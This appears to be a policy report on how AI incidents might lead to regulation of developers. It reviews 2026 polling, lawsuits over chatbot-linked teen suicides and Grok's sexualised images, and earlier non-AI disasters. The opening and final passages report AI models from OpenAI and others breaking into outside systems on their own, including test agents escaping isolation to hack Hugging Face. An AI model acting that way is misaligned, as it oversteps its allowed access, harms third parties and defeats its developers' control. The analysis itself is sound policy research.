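| Navigator Research | Wants more regulation of AI | 60% (December 2025) | 66% (October 2026) | +0.6 |
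| Navigator Research | AI is a top-five issue | 7% (December 2025) | 11% (August 2026) | +0.5 |
| Navigator Research | AI is a top-five issue | 11% (August 2026) | 21% (October 2026) | +5 |

Support for regulation rose by about half a point a month in all three polls, although only Navigator's period included the aftermath of the incidents. The polls asked different questions, so the comparison is rough. But if support was already growing at that rate, Navigator should have found a rise of five or six points even if no model had escaped a test. The incidents may have increased support further, but the polls show little evidence of it.

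Nobody could attribute even a larger rise in support to a single incident. *Multiple Polls Find Most Americans Think AI is Moving Too Fast* (Hendrix, 2026) lists some of the events of those months. Models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta intruded on other organisations' systems, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called on the industry to moderate its pace, and President Trump rejected a slowdown. The midterm election campaign was also under way. There is no control group for any of this, so polls cannot show how opinion would have changed without the Hugging Face hack.

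Differences in question wording can affect poll results by more than any of these changes. Hendrix compared five national polls from 2026 and found that the share of Americans who thought AI was moving too fast, or should slow down, ranged from 55% to 77%. AP-NORC's *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (2026), which polled 2,140 adults in late September with a margin of error of 2.9 points, found 64%. Two days after those interviews ended, Quinnipiac published a poll in which 30% wanted companies to stop developing powerful AI until its safety could be evaluated and another 47% wanted them to slow down. The total of 77% is 13 points higher than AP-NORC's figure, though the polls were published just over a week apart. Someone who used one as the "before" poll and the other as the "after" poll could mistake this gap for a rise or fall in concern, depending on which they put first.

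### High support, low priority

Support for regulation was already high before the summer, so it had little room to grow. In a Fox News poll in May 2026, 77% of registered voters said it was extremely or very urgent for the federal government to address AI regulation. In June, *The AI Safety Majority* (2026), from the advocacy group AI Policy Institute, found that likely voters preferred mandatory safety standards to every alternative offered (1,007 respondents, margin of error 4.2 points). The institute also reported that 86% wanted a guaranteed off switch for the most powerful systems.

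The same month, Verasight's *Americans want better AI safety guardrails* (2026) reported that 89% of 1,690 adults supported independent review of the most powerful systems before deployment, with a margin of error of 2.8 points. A disaster could raise that figure by at most 11 points, and some of the remaining 11% presumably object to regulation on principle.

Support has more room to grow stronger than to spread. In Verasight's poll, 53% of respondents strongly supported independent review, and another 36% supported it less strongly. Agreeing with a pollster takes little effort, and most of these Americans wanted other things from Congress first. In Navigator's October poll, 61% put inflation and the cost of living among their top five issues, against 21% for AI. But AI's figure had almost doubled since August, after rising by only four points in the previous eight months, and it now matched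 the figures for crime and taxes. This rise is the clearest sign that the events of those months changed public opinion, though we can't tell from it whether the incidents, Amodei's call or the election campaign mattered most.

How much the public prioritizes AI may matter more to getting a law passed than how many people support regulation. Trippenbach and colleagues cite research which found that politicians and interest groups mostly determine policy on issues the public does not consider important. A majority of the public has supported AI regulation for some time, yet Congress has enacted no binding rules on frontier developers, so a few more points of support would probably not change that. Candidates might respond to voters who care enough about AI to choose between them on it. Quinnipiac University's *Generic Ballot For Control Of U.S. House* (2026) found that 71% preferred candidates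 who support stricter AI guardrails. However, neither party has a large advantage on the issue. AP-NORC found that 23% trusted the Democrats more on AI, 21% trusted the Republicans more, and 39% trusted neither.

In a September Quinnipiac poll, after a summer in which AI models broke into systems on their own, 52% of Americans said they worried more about humans using AI to harm humanity, while 33% worried more about autonomous AI agents. People tend to blame a malicious user most, so disasters caused by misuse may be among the less likely to lead to rules on developers, even though the public fears them more.

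## Past AI incidents in which the model maker was blamed

Since 2018, courts, prosecutors and regulators have handled real AI incidents, rather than the invented or distant ones used in experiments and polls. They have sometimes blamed the company that made the AI and sometimes a driver, an airline or a lawyer. The cases are few, but they are a rough test of what draws blame to the maker and what kind of rule follows.

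### Sewell Setzer and Character.AI

Sewell Setzer III, a 14-year-old in Florida, died by suicide in February 2024 after long, intimate conversations with a chatbot playing a *Game of Thrones* character on Character.AI. People use the app to talk to AI characters, most of them created by other users. According to his mother, Megan Garcia, the bot told him shortly before his death that it loved him and urged him to return to it (MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East, *Google, Character.AI Move Toward Settling Teen Harm Lawsuits*). She sued in October 2024. Her lawyers argued that the app had almost no means of protecting him or alerting an adult, and that the bot misleadingly presented itself as a friend, a romantic partner and even a psychotherapist (summarised in LegalReader, *Google and Character.AI Settle Wrongful Death Lawsuit with Florida Mother*, 2026).

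Character.AI was a start-up, and its models were not among the most capable of their time. But Garcia also sued its founders, Noam Shazeer and Daniel De Freitas, and Google, which is a frontier developer. *Google and Character.AI agree to settle lawsuits over teen suicides* (Nolan, 2026) reports that lawyers claimed the founders had developed the underlying technology at Google, while working on its conversational model LaMDA, and had left in 2021 after Google refused to release their chatbot. It also reports that Google rehired both men in August 2024 and licensed some of Character.AI's technology in a $2.7 billion deal.

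Character.AI argued that the First Amendment's protection of free speech barred the suit. In May 2025 the federal judge, Anne Conway, let the suit proceed. She treated the app as a product for claims about its design, and she allowed Garcia to argue that Google was liable as the maker of a component. If other courts accept that argument, a developer that only supplies a model to someone else's app could face a product liability claim.

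No jury tested any of this, because in January 2026 the defendants agreed to settle with Garcia and with families in other states, on undisclosed terms and without admitting liability. Character.AI had by then barred under-18s from open-ended chats. In October 2026 it filed for Chapter 11 bankruptcy and put itself up for sale, blaming "significant legal, regulatory, and operational headwinds". Harrison Dupré (2026), in *Google-Tied AI Startup Once Valued at a Billion Dollars Declares Bankruptcy*, also notes that the company had trouble earning revenue, so the lawsuits were probably only part of the cause.

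### Adam Raine and ChatGPT

Adam Raine, a 16-year-old Californian, began using ChatGPT for schoolwork in September 2024 and was soon discussing suicidal thoughts with it. He died in April 2025. That August his parents sued OpenAI and its chief executive, Sam Altman, for wrongful death, strict product liability and negligence. They claimed that ChatGPT had given their son instructions and that OpenAI had failed to warn parents about dangers it knew of. According to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Hit With Suit From Family of Teen Who Died by Suicide* (2025), they also alleged that OpenAI had technology that blocked users who sought copyrighted material but chose not to use it on conversations about self-harm.

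OpenAI denied that ChatGPT caused Raine's death. It said that the chatbot had directed him to seek help more than 100 times, and that he had described suicidal thoughts dating from several years before he first used it (Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not to Blame in Teen's Death by Suicide* (2025)). The company also argued that he had broken its terms of use and deliberately worked around its safety filters (The Decoder's *OpenAI rejects ChatGPT's blame for teen's suicide*). In effect, OpenAI blamed the victim for misusing its product. The family's lawyer, Jay Edelson, replied that OpenAI "tries to find fault in everyone else" (Carrier Management, 2025).

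OpenAI has an arguable case on causation, since many things contribute to a suicide. Carro and Lagnado found in bank-hacking experiments that people readily blame developers. Their paper opens with the Setzer and Raine cases, and it notes that parental oversight and the government's role in protecting minors could also count among the causes. A court has to decide which of these causes the law should recognise.

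At the end of January 2026, a San Francisco judge ordered that 13 lawsuits against OpenAI, including the Raines', proceed together (Daily Journal's *OpenAI faces coordinated state cases claiming ChatGPT caused suicides* (2026)). By December there were 33 (The San Francisco Focal's *Lebanese Family Joins San Francisco Lawsuit Against OpenAI Over Teen's Suicide* (2026)). The newest plaintiffs include the father of Mathias Habib, a 15-year-old in Lebanon.

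The main legal dispute in these cases is whether ChatGPT is a product or, as OpenAI says, a service. If it is a service, the families would have to prove that OpenAI was careless. If it is a product, they could win under strict liability by showing that a defect in its design caused the harm, however careful OpenAI had been. The families say the design is defective because it puts emotional intimacy ahead of safety.

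State governments have also sued OpenAI. Florida did so in June 2026, and on 14 October the attorneys general of Arizona, Arkansas, Idaho, Iowa, Kansas, Montana, Nebraska and West Virginia filed separate but coordinated suits. These eight suits mainly accuse the company of claiming its products were safe when they were harmful, according to *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026). This may be easier to prove than the families' claims, because a state that accuses a company of deceiving consumers does not usually have to show that the product caused a particular death.

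### Grok's sexualised images

At the end of December 2025, users of the social network X began asking Grok, the chatbot made by Elon Musk's company xAI, to edit photographs of women to show them in bikinis or underwear. Grok posted the results publicly, often in reply to the woman's own post. Some of the pictures showed children. The Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, estimated from a sample of 20,000 images that Grok had produced about three million sexualised pictures in 11 days, including about 23,000 that appeared to show children.

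The people who asked Grok for these pictures knew what they were doing, so this was misuse. Musk said that anyone who used Grok to make illegal content would face the same consequences as someone who uploaded it. Authorities still acted against his companies. Indonesia and Malaysia temporarily blocked Grok. On 12 January 2026 Ofcom, the British communications regulator, began investigating X under the Online Safety Act. California's attorney general announced an investigation two days later and soon ordered xAI to stop. The European Commission opened proceedings against X on 26 January, and French prosecutors searched its Paris offices in February. xAI first restricted the image tools to paying subscribers and then said it would stop Grok from putting real people in revealing clothing.

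The users were the only people between xAI and the victims. xAI had trained the model, ran it as a chatbot and owned the network that displayed the pictures. It could also have prevented the harm far more easily than the police could, because it only had to change one image tool, while the police would have had to pursue a great many anonymous users.

### When a driver, an airline or a lawyer took the blame

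On the night of 18 March 2018, a self-driving test car operated by Uber hit and killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The US National Transportation Safety Board found that the car's sensors had detected her 5.6 seconds before the impact, but the software never identified her as a pedestrian. When its software was driving, Uber also disabled the car's built-in Volvo emergency braking. The safety driver, Rafaela Vasquez, was looking at her phone.

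The investigators named the driver's inattention as the probable cause and Uber's weak safety practices as a contributing factor. Days before the crash, a manager had warned Uber executives by email about how often the cars had accidents, but a county prosecutor found no basis for criminal charges against the company. The driver, Vasquez, was charged with negligent homicide, pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023 and received three years' probation. Uber settled with Herzberg's relatives within two weeks of her death, so no civil trial examined the software.

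After his grandmother died in 2022, Jake Moffatt asked the chatbot on Air Canada's website about reduced fares for bereaved passengers. It wrongly told him that he could buy a full-price ticket and claim the discount afterwards. The airline refused to pay and suggested to a tribunal in British Columbia that the chatbot was a separate legal entity, responsible for its own actions. In 2024 the tribunal rejected this argument and ordered the airline to pay about 800 Canadian dollars, including interest and fees. The company that supplied the chatbot's technology played no part in the case.

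In *Mata v. Avianca*, a personal injury lawsuit in New York, two lawyers filed a brief that cited court decisions ChatGPT had made up. When the judge asked for copies of the decisions, they submitted invented text. In June 2023 he fined them and their firm $5,000. He wrote that using a reliable AI tool is not improper, but that lawyers have a duty to check what they file. Courts in many countries have since penalised lawyers for the same mistake, but have not made OpenAI pay for it.

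Mark Walters, a radio host, sued OpenAI after ChatGPT falsely told a journalist that he had been accused of embezzlement. But in May 2025 a Georgia court ruled for OpenAI, partly because the company had warned users that ChatGPT could make mistakes and the journalist had not believed the claim.

### Tesla's share of the fault

Tesla sells Autopilot to ordinary drivers, who must keep watching the road while it steers and controls the speed. When people have died, the driver has usually taken the blame. In California, a driver whose Tesla ran a red light on Autopilot in 2019 and killed two people pleaded no contest to vehicular manslaughter, and a jury cleared Tesla in 2023 over another fatal crash.

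In August 2025, a federal jury in Miami found Tesla partly responsible for a fatal 2019 crash in Key Largo. George McGee was driving a Tesla on Autopilot when he reached for his dropped phone. The car went through a junction and hit two people standing beside a parked vehicle, killing Naibel Benavides Leon, who was 22, and badly injuring her boyfriend. The jury assigned 67% of the fault to McGee and 33% to Tesla. Tesla's share of the roughly $129 million in compensation was about $43 million, and the jury added $200 million in punitive damages, for a total of about $243 million.

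Punitive damages for Tesla's conduct make up most of that sum and are nearly five times the company's share of the compensation. Jurors had seen evidence that Tesla let drivers use Autopilot on roads it was not designed for, although federal investigators had asked the company in 2017 to prevent this. The victims' lawyers had also recovered crash data that Tesla had said it could not find. The driver admitted fault, and the jury assigned him most of the blame.

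### What the blamed makers had in common

Four features might explain why the maker is blamed: it sold a consumer product under its own brand, the victim was sympathetic, there was evidence that the company knew of the danger, and no user was malicious. A fifth, from the table, is whether somebody else had a duty to check what the AI was doing.

| Case | Maker's own consumer brand | Sympathetic victim | Evidence that the maker knew | Nobody meant harm | Somebody else had a duty to check | Where blame has landed |
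|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Setzer | Yes | Yes | Alleged | Yes | No | Maker (settled) |
| Raine | Yes | Yes | Alleged | Yes | No | Maker (disputed in court) |
| Grok | Yes | Yes | Yes, once complaints spread | No | No | Maker |
| Tesla, Florida | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Driver | Driver 67%, maker 33% |
| Uber | No, a test car | Yes | Yes | Yes | Safety driver | Driver |
| Air Canada | No | Yes | No | Yes | Airline | Airline |
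| Invented citations | Yes | Hardly | Yes, and it warned users | Yes | Lawyer | Lawyer |

Whether a model maker has a consumer brand predicts fairly well whether it will be blamed. All four makers that took at least some of the blame sold their own product to the public, and among the other three cases only the invented citations came from such a product. This is partly because a brand tells the public who made the product, whereas hardly anyone knows who built Air Canada's chatbot.

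Sympathy for the victim seems necessary but not sufficient. Herzberg's death was as serious as any of the others, but prosecutors did not charge Uber. The same seems largely true of evidence that the company knew of the danger. Such evidence probably explains the size of the Tesla verdict, and it is central to the states' suits against OpenAI, which cite whistleblowers and an unfulfilled pledge to spend more computing power on safety research. But a manager had warned Uber by email, and prosecutors still charged only the driver.

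The absence of a malicious user does not distinguish the cases in which the maker was blamed from those in which it was not. Nobody meant harm in the Uber, Air Canada and citation cases, yet the maker escaped blame in all three, while Grok's users did mean harm and xAI was blamed. This seems to conflict with the blame experiments, in which the user's intent mattered most. But Grok is the only clear case of misuse in the table, and it is unusual because xAI itself published what users had asked for.

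A lawsuit in Florida is a better test. After a gunman attacked Florida State University in April 2025, a widow sued OpenAI, alleging that ChatGPT had helped him plan the shooting that killed her husband. OpenAI has asked a federal court to dismiss the suit, arguing that it could not have known what the gunman planned and had no duty to warn anyone (Law360's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes*). The widow has answered that the First Amendment doesn't protect the company either (Law360's *Widow Says Free Speech Can't Shield OpenAI In Shooting Suit*). If she wins, developers will be less able to defend themselves by pointing to a malicious user than the experiments suggest.

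The fifth feature in the table, whether someone else was supposed to check the AI, best predicts who was blamed. A safety driver, an airline and a lawyer each took the blame for AI they were supposed to check, and Tesla shared it with a driver who was supposed to be watching. Setzer, Raine and the women in Grok's pictures had no such duty, and the developers were blamed. This suggests that developers are less likely to be blamed when they sell to businesses and professionals than when they deal with the public directly. However, I added this feature after looking at the cases, so it was bound to fit them well, and seven well-known cases are too few to give a probability.

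### The rules that followed

The deaths of Setzer and Raine led to legislation. California's governor signed SB 243 on 13 October 2025, and it took effect in January 2026. It covers companion chatbots, meaning AI systems that hold human-like conversations and can meet a user's social needs, and it exempts bots used only for customer service. Operators must have a protocol for dealing with suicidal users and refer them to crisis services. When operators know that a user is a minor, they must remind the user every three hours to take a break and that the chatbot is not human. Injured users can sue for at least $1,000 per violation. A similar New York law took effect in November 2025.

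SB 243 applies to whoever makes the chatbot available to the public, however capable the model is. It can therefore cover OpenAI as the operator of ChatGPT, but not a developer that only supplies a model to a companion app. The deaths shaped SB 243 but not SB 53, California's law on frontier developers, which the governor had signed two weeks earlier. The suicide of a single user after conversations with a chatbot is not among the kinds of incident that SB 53 makes reportable.

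Governments reacted to Grok with measures against sexual deepfakes. British ministers brought into force a law making it a crime to create intimate images of someone without consent, and promised to outlaw tools made for "nudifying" people. The US Senate passed the DEFIANCE Act, which would let victims sue the people who make or spread such images. European lawmakers took up an amendment to the AI Act that would ban nudifying systems. The ban would apply to the companies that make these systems, but only because of this one kind of output, regardless of what else their models could do.

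As a frontier developer, xAI already had duties under the AI Act, but the European Commission could not enforce them until August 2026. It therefore responded in January under the Digital Services Act, a law on online platforms. Regulators who need to act quickly use the powers they already have, which in most countries concern platforms, consumers and privacy.

After the Uber crash, Arizona's governor suspended the company's tests, and in 2021 the federal road safety agency ordered companies to report serious crashes involving automated driving. The order resembles SB 53's incident reporting requirement for frontier developers and binds the makers directly, but it covers only vehicles. In December 2023, after an investigation by the same agency, Tesla recalled about two million cars to add warnings for inattentive drivers. The Air Canada decision relied on existing law. Some judges began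 to require lawyers to disclose or verify their use of AI, which again put the burden on the lawyers.

There was good reason to keep these rules narrow, because the harm came from how companies had designed and marketed particular products, and a weaker model could have done much the same damage. Character.AI's models were not at the frontier, and websites that "undress" photographs existed for years before Grok could do it. A law that applied only to models trained with enormous computing power would not have covered many of the companies responsible. A frontier law makes more sense as a response to harm that only the most capable models could have caused, and none of these cases involved such harm.

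The courts may go further than the legislatures. If the San Francisco court decides that ChatGPT is a product, OpenAI will be strictly liable for design defects without any new statute, and other developers of consumer chatbots can expect the same. That rule would still be for consumer products. The new state lawsuits come closest to addressing frontier models, since they also complain of "rogue" agents and cite OpenAI's admissions about the Hugging Face hack. Bernard and Hendrix note that Iowa has gone furthest, with a separate count about how OpenAI tests autonomous agents.

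## Earlier disasters in which regulation reached the manufacturer

No AI system has yet caused a disaster as deadly as an airliner crash, so the best evidence on how governments would respond to one comes from disasters involving other products. According to *Policy Tragedy and the Emergence of Regulation* (2007), scholars commonly accept that new regulatory laws follow tragedies and scandals. The rival view, capture theory, holds that industries tend to get the regulation that suits them. American history gives some support to both views. After four well-known disasters, the government placed new duties on manufacturers, but after three others it placed them mostly on other parties or imposed none.

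### Two drug disasters and two stalled bills

In September 1937 the S.E. Massengill Company of Tennessee began shipping Elixir Sulfanilamide, a liquid form of one of the first drugs that worked against bacterial infections. Its chief chemist had dissolved the drug in diethylene glycol, a poison normally used as antifreeze. The company checked the mixture's flavour, appearance and smell but didn't test its toxicity, which the law didn't require. The elixir killed more than 100 people in 15 states, many of them children with sore throats.

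*Taste of Raspberries, Taste of Death* (Ballentine, 1981) describes how Food and Drug Administration (FDA) inspectors tracked down nearly all the remaining stock of Massengill's elixir. They could seize it only because the word "elixir" implied that it contained alcohol, which it didn't. If Massengill had called it a "solution", the company would have broken no law.

The FDA already wanted a stronger statute, and a bill had been stalled in Congress for five years, according to *Part II*, an official FDA history. The disaster got the bill passed and led Congress to add the bill's most important duty on manufacturers, which was to show that a new drug was safe before selling it. President Roosevelt signed the bill on 25 June 1938, a little over eight months after the agency first heard of the deaths.

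That duty later helped protect Americans from thalidomide, a sedative that doctors in dozens of countries gave to pregnant women for morning sickness. The drug caused 8,000 to 10,000 birth defects worldwide and an unknown number of stillbirths. In the United States, an FDA medical officer, Frances Kelsey, refused to approve it because the company had not shown it was safe. About 17 American babies had thalidomide injuries, according to FDA's *50th Anniversary of the Kefauver-Harris Drug Amendments of 1962*, an interview with the agency's historian, John Swann. In about seven of those cases, parents had brought the drug from abroad. The rest came from a supposed trial in which the company supplied the drug to more than 1,000 doctors.

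Senator Estes Kefauver began investigating the drug industry in 1959, mainly because of its prices, and introduced a bill in 1961. Drug companies and the American Medical Association opposed it, and the White House did not support it. Early press reports on thalidomide attracted little notice. In July 1962 Kefauver's staff leaked the story of Kelsey's refusal to approve the drug to the Washington Post, which put it on the front page. President Kennedy signed the bill on 10 October, less than three months later.

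The new law required manufacturers to prove that their drugs worked. Thalidomide worked as a sedative, so this requirement would not have kept it off the market. Kefauver had wanted the requirement because a former drug executive testified at his hearings that some products did nothing. Other provisions addressed the scandal more directly, such as closer FDA monitoring of trials and the informed consent of patients. On the whole, though, Congress passed a bill it was already considering.

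The new duties also contributed to a fall in drug approvals. The FDA approved an average of 46.2 new single-drug products a year before the law and 15.7 a year in the following decade, according to Tantibanchachai's *US Regulatory Response to Thalidomide (1950-2000)*. Other changes in the industry may explain part of the fall.

### A poisoner nobody caught

Starting on 29 September 1982, seven people in the Chicago area died after taking capsules of the painkiller Extra-Strength Tylenol that somebody had laced with cyanide. Investigators cleared the manufacturer, Johnson & Johnson, and concluded that the poisoner had tampered with bottles on shop shelves. No one has been convicted of the murders.

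On 5 November 1982, 37 days after the first poisoning deaths, the FDA ordered manufacturers to package most non-prescription medicines so that customers could see if anyone had opened them. Congress passed a law against poisoners the following year. That law was the obvious response, given that participants in the blame experiments judged a person who set out to commit the crime most harshly.

The House held a hearing two weeks after the first Tylenol deaths, and drug companies asked for federal action, as HeinOnline's *Poison on the Shelves* (2020) recounts. Johnson & Johnson, which had recalled $100 million worth of Tylenol, wrote to the health secretary two days before the FDA acted. Its *Letter to the Honorable Richard S. Schweiker* (1982) called regulation "necessary to restore consumer confidence".

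Companies also faced differing local packaging rules, because Cook County, which includes Chicago, had passed an ordinance and the city had proposed another. The federal rule overrode them. Hamm (1983), in *An Economic Study of the New Tamper-Resistant Packaging Regulation*, quotes the FDA's estimate that the federal rule would cost one or two cents a package, or $20–40 million a year across about two billion packages.

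The Tylenol case is a counterexample to the five-step path from harm to rule, which requires people to blame the manufacturer. Hardly anyone thought Johnson & Johnson was at fault. A company that can prevent the next crime at low cost may face a new duty even if everyone agrees it did nothing wrong.

Deaths from tampering continued after the seals were introduced. FDA's *Tamper-Evident Packaging Requirements for Over-the-Counter Human Drug Products* (1998) links three deaths in 1986 and two in 1991 to capsules that people had tampered with. The agency tightened its rule in 1989, about three years after the 1986 deaths, and again in 1998, nearly eight years after the 1991 deaths. Its original rule had taken five weeks. By 1998 few unsealed capsules remained on sale, and the change was less urgent.

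### Two crashes of the same aircraft

A Boeing 737 MAX crashed off Indonesia on 29 October 2018, killing all 189 people on board. Flight-control software called MCAS had repeatedly pushed the nose down because a faulty sensor indicated that it was too high. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) responded by ordering US airlines to adopt new procedures for pilots. On 10 March 2019 another 737 MAX crashed in Ethiopia for the same reason, killing 157. The FAA grounded the aircraft after this second crash, but only once China and the European Union had done so.

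The FAA had delegated much of the aircraft's certification to Boeing employees. In January 2021 Boeing agreed to pay more than $2.5 billion, mostly to airlines, to resolve a charge that it had deceived the agency about MCAS.

Congress acted slightly sooner than the prosecutors. The House passed a bill in November 2020 without a recorded vote (AIN's *House Clears Aircraft Certification Reform Act* (2020)), and the president signed the final version on 27 December, 21 months after the second crash. According to *Legislative Reforms to Commercial Aircraft Certification* (Elias, 2021), manufacturers must run a formal system for finding and managing safety risks, and they must disclose safety-critical features of a design to the FAA or face fines of up to $1 million per violation. Supervisors may not pressure employees who do certification work. The law also repealed two provisions from 2018 that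 told the FAA to streamline certification.

The safety-management duty took much longer. Congress had wanted a final rule by about January 2023, but the FAA published it on 26 April 2024, according to *SMS for Design and Manufacturing Organizations*. The rule took effect a month later, more than five years after the second crash. Even when a disaster leads to a statute within two years, the manufacturer's main new duty may not take effect until several years after that.

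### Guns, fertiliser and a reactor

Mass shootings have killed hundreds of Americans without leading to lasting federal duties on gun makers. When more than 40 cities sued the industry, Congress protected it with the Protection of Lawful Commerce in Arms Act. The bill passed 65–31 in the Senate and 283–144 in the House, and President George W. Bush signed it on 26 October 2005 (Gun Owners of America's *Protection of Lawful Commerce in Arms Act 101*). The Center for American Progress, a think tank critical of the law, attributes it to heavy lobbying by gun companies.

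The Protection of Lawful Commerce in Arms Act bars most lawsuits against gun manufacturers and dealers over the criminal use of their guns, with six exceptions, according to Chu's 2012 report of the same name. One exception helped families of the children killed at Sandy Hook Elementary School win a $73 million settlement from the insurers of the gun maker Remington. But the Supreme Court has since applied the immunity to a suit by the government of Mexico, according to a 2025 Congressional Research Service report, also of the same name.

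The one partial exception followed a 2017 shooting in Las Vegas, where a gunman killed 60 people with rifles fitted with bump stocks, which let a semi-automatic rifle fire almost as fast as a machine gun. Even the National Rifle Association called for more regulation of bump stocks. With so little opposition, the government was able to ban them in December 2018 under an old law on machine guns. The Supreme Court struck down the ban in 2024, ruling that the law did not cover bump stocks and that the regulator therefore lacked the power to ban them.

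The Oklahoma City bombing killed 168 people on 19 April 1995. Much of the explosive was ammonium nitrate, a common fertiliser that the bombers had bought. The anti-terrorism law that followed a year later ordered a study of whether manufacturers could make such chemicals harmless. In 1998 a National Research Council committee reported that it knew of no practical additive that would reliably stop the fertiliser from exploding. In 2007 Congress told the Department of Homeland Security to register the people who sell and buy it. The department proposed rules in 2011 and had still not finished them more than a decade later. By then the courts had convicted the bombers, and the government had executed one of them.

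A reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania partly melted down on 28 March 1979. The accident released very little radiation and caused no immediate deaths, but about 140,000 people left the area. According to The Option Space, a newsletter that has compared disasters for lessons about AI, the reforms centred on operator training, emergency planning and how people work with the controls. The companies that ran reactors also set up their own inspection body.

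The manufacturer, Babcock & Wilcox, also had a part in the accident. A valve had stuck open in a similar way at another of its reactors 18 months earlier. An engineer at the company urged it to warn its customers, but the warning never reached them. Regulators still concentrated on the plant operators, who had made mistakes during the accident and held the licences through which the government controlled nuclear power. The manufacturers suffered mainly because utilities cancelled many planned reactors.

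### Disasters that changed nothing

Any four disasters that led to rules will have something in common, but it may not be why the rules followed. Comparing them with the three that did not lead to rules helps, but those were also hand-picked. A fairer test would take every disaster of one kind and count how often a rule followed.

*The Impact of Mass Shootings on Gun Policy* (Luca, Malhotra and Poliquin, 2019) compares gun legislation over about 25 years in American states that had just had a mass shooting with legislation in states that had not. A shooting raised the number of gun bills introduced over the next year by 15%, but had no significant effect on the number of laws that tightened restrictions. Where Republicans controlled the legislature, a shooting doubled the number of laws that loosened restrictions.

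The method may miss some effects, because a shooting as notorious as Sandy Hook can influence every state at once. The study is still a reason not to expect a disaster to push legislators in one direction. Many will use it to pass laws they already favoured, which could include laws that help AI developers.

Other drug poisonings had not forced Congress to act, although the FDA was asking for the same bill. In 1937 the agency's commissioner, Walter Campbell, complained that another new drug, dinitrophenol, had killed and blinded people for years and was still doing so. He also listed deaths from a rheumatism remedy and poisonings from radium preparations (Ballentine). Elixir Sulfanilamide, by contrast, killed its victims within weeks, and the cause was obvious. The American Medical Association's laboratory isolated the poison soon after the first reports.

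| Disaster | Deaths | Time until a law or rule bound makers | Fix only makers could provide | Regulator with power over makers | Bill already drafted | Weak opposition |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Elixir Sulfanilamide | More than 100 | 8 months | Yes | Limited | Yes | Mostly |
| Thalidomide | Unknown (8,000–10,000 birth defects) | 3 months from the front-page story | Yes, but expensive | Yes | Yes | Only after the story |
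| Tylenol | 7 | 5 weeks | Yes | Yes | Not needed | Yes |
| Boeing 737 MAX | 346 | 21 months from the second crash | Yes | Yes | No | Yes |
| Mass shootings | Hundreds | No lasting federal rule | No | No | Yes | No |
| Oklahoma City | 168 | No rule in force | No | No | No | Mixed |
| Three Mile Island | None immediately | Few rules on makers | No | Mainly over operators | No | Unclear |

The number of deaths predicts very little in these cases. A disaster that killed seven people led to a rule in five weeks, while one that killed 168 led to a rule that is still unfinished. Seven cases are too few to show which condition matters most, and some of the entries are judgement calls.

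*The Option Space* compared disasters with different outcomes and reached a partly similar list of conditions, though it studied what leads to international treaties. Its conditions include an existing institution, a ready solution, favourable politics and clear attribution. The cases in the table cannot test the last of these, because investigators eventually established the cause in all of them. Thalidomide was on sale for years before two doctors linked it to the birth defects, and it led to no new rule in that time. The cause of an AI disaster may be harder to trace than a poisoned bottle, so this history probably makes regulation look easier than it will be.

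### How frontier developers compare

Having few identifiable manufacturers probably makes a rule easier to write and enforce, but it doesn't separate the successes from the failures. Hamm counted 82 companies that made medicines covered by the packaging rule, while only four American companies built large reactors at the time of Three Mile Island. There are about as few frontier AI developers as there were reactor builders. But it can be harder to tell which developer is responsible for a harm, because an aircraft's wreckage shows who built it, while malicious code may not show which model wrote it.

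The cases divide more clearly by whether only the manufacturer could provide the fix. A few animal tests would have shown that Elixir Sulfanilamide was poisonous, and Boeing could correct MCAS with a software update. There is no comparable fix for a rifle that works as its maker intended, and the owner of Three Mile Island could retrain its own staff.

Whether the developer is best placed to prevent an AI disaster depends on the event. If a model escapes from its developer's test, only the developer could have isolated the test computers, and it could have done so cheaply. If a hospital's AI agent deletes patient records, the hospital can restrict what the agent may access, and legislators may require only that. Misuse falls between these cases. A developer can train its model to refuse harmful requests and can close suspicious accounts, but a determined criminal may get around these measures.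 Regulators may still require them, as the FDA required seals after the Tylenol poisonings even though the seals were imperfect.

The biggest difference between American AI developers and American drug or aircraft makers is that no federal statute puts an agency in charge of the safety of AI models. The FDA could write its packaging rule in five weeks because it already had the authority. Rules for AI developers would probably take closer to the 8 months of the 1938 drug law or the 21 months of the Boeing law. The European Commission is closer to the FDA's position, because it already has powers over the most capable models.

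American agencies have authority over many deployers, such as banks, hospitals and pipeline companies. When the only available regulator oversees operators, new duties tend to fall on them, as they did after the Three Mile Island accident and the Colonial Pipeline cyberattack.

Having a bill already drafted seems to affect how quickly lawmakers respond more than whether they respond. Both drug laws passed within months because a bill was ready, while Congress had to write the Boeing law from scratch. But proposals have always been plentiful in gun policy, where Poliquin, one of the researchers who studied mass shootings, counted more than 20,000 state firearm bills and nearly 3,200 enacted laws between 1990 and 2014.

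Frontier developers already face several bills in Congress and a proposed second RAISE Act in New York. After a disaster, legislators might well pass one of these even if it fits the event badly, much as thalidomide, which caused birth defects, led to a rule that drugs must be proven effective. For example, a bill centred on audits could become law after an accident that no audit would have caught.

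Opposition is the hardest condition to judge. Gun makers have the support of millions of owners, many of whom vote on the issue. Frontier developers have money and lobbyists but, so far, no comparable bloc of voters. Some developers may also come to want a federal rule, for the same reasons Johnson & Johnson did. Customers who have lost confidence might return if the government vouched for safety, and a single national standard could replace the growing set of state laws. That standard might be weaker than the laws it replaced.

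The lawsuits against OpenAI could instead lead Congress to shield AI developers from liability. City governments sued gun makers partly because legislatures would not regulate them, and Congress responded by giving the companies immunity. If AI developers lose large verdicts, they will have a strong reason to ask for the same protection, and a disaster caused by a criminal would give them their best argument for it.

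## When a developer loses control of its own model

When a model does damage during its developer's own tests, the public has no criminal to blame, as it would if a criminal had misused the model, and often no customer either. This happened at several companies in 2026. The most serious case came in July, when models that OpenAI was testing broke into the model-sharing site Hugging Face.

### How the models got into Hugging Face

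OpenAI was measuring how well its models could hack, using a test called ExploitGym. It has 898 exercises, each requiring an AI agent to break into a piece of software and retrieve a hidden answer. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), the agents worked on isolated virtual computers without internet access, but with fewer of the safeguards that stop the company's public models from hacking. Most of the agents behind the Hugging Face break-in ran on a research model that OpenAI never meant to release.

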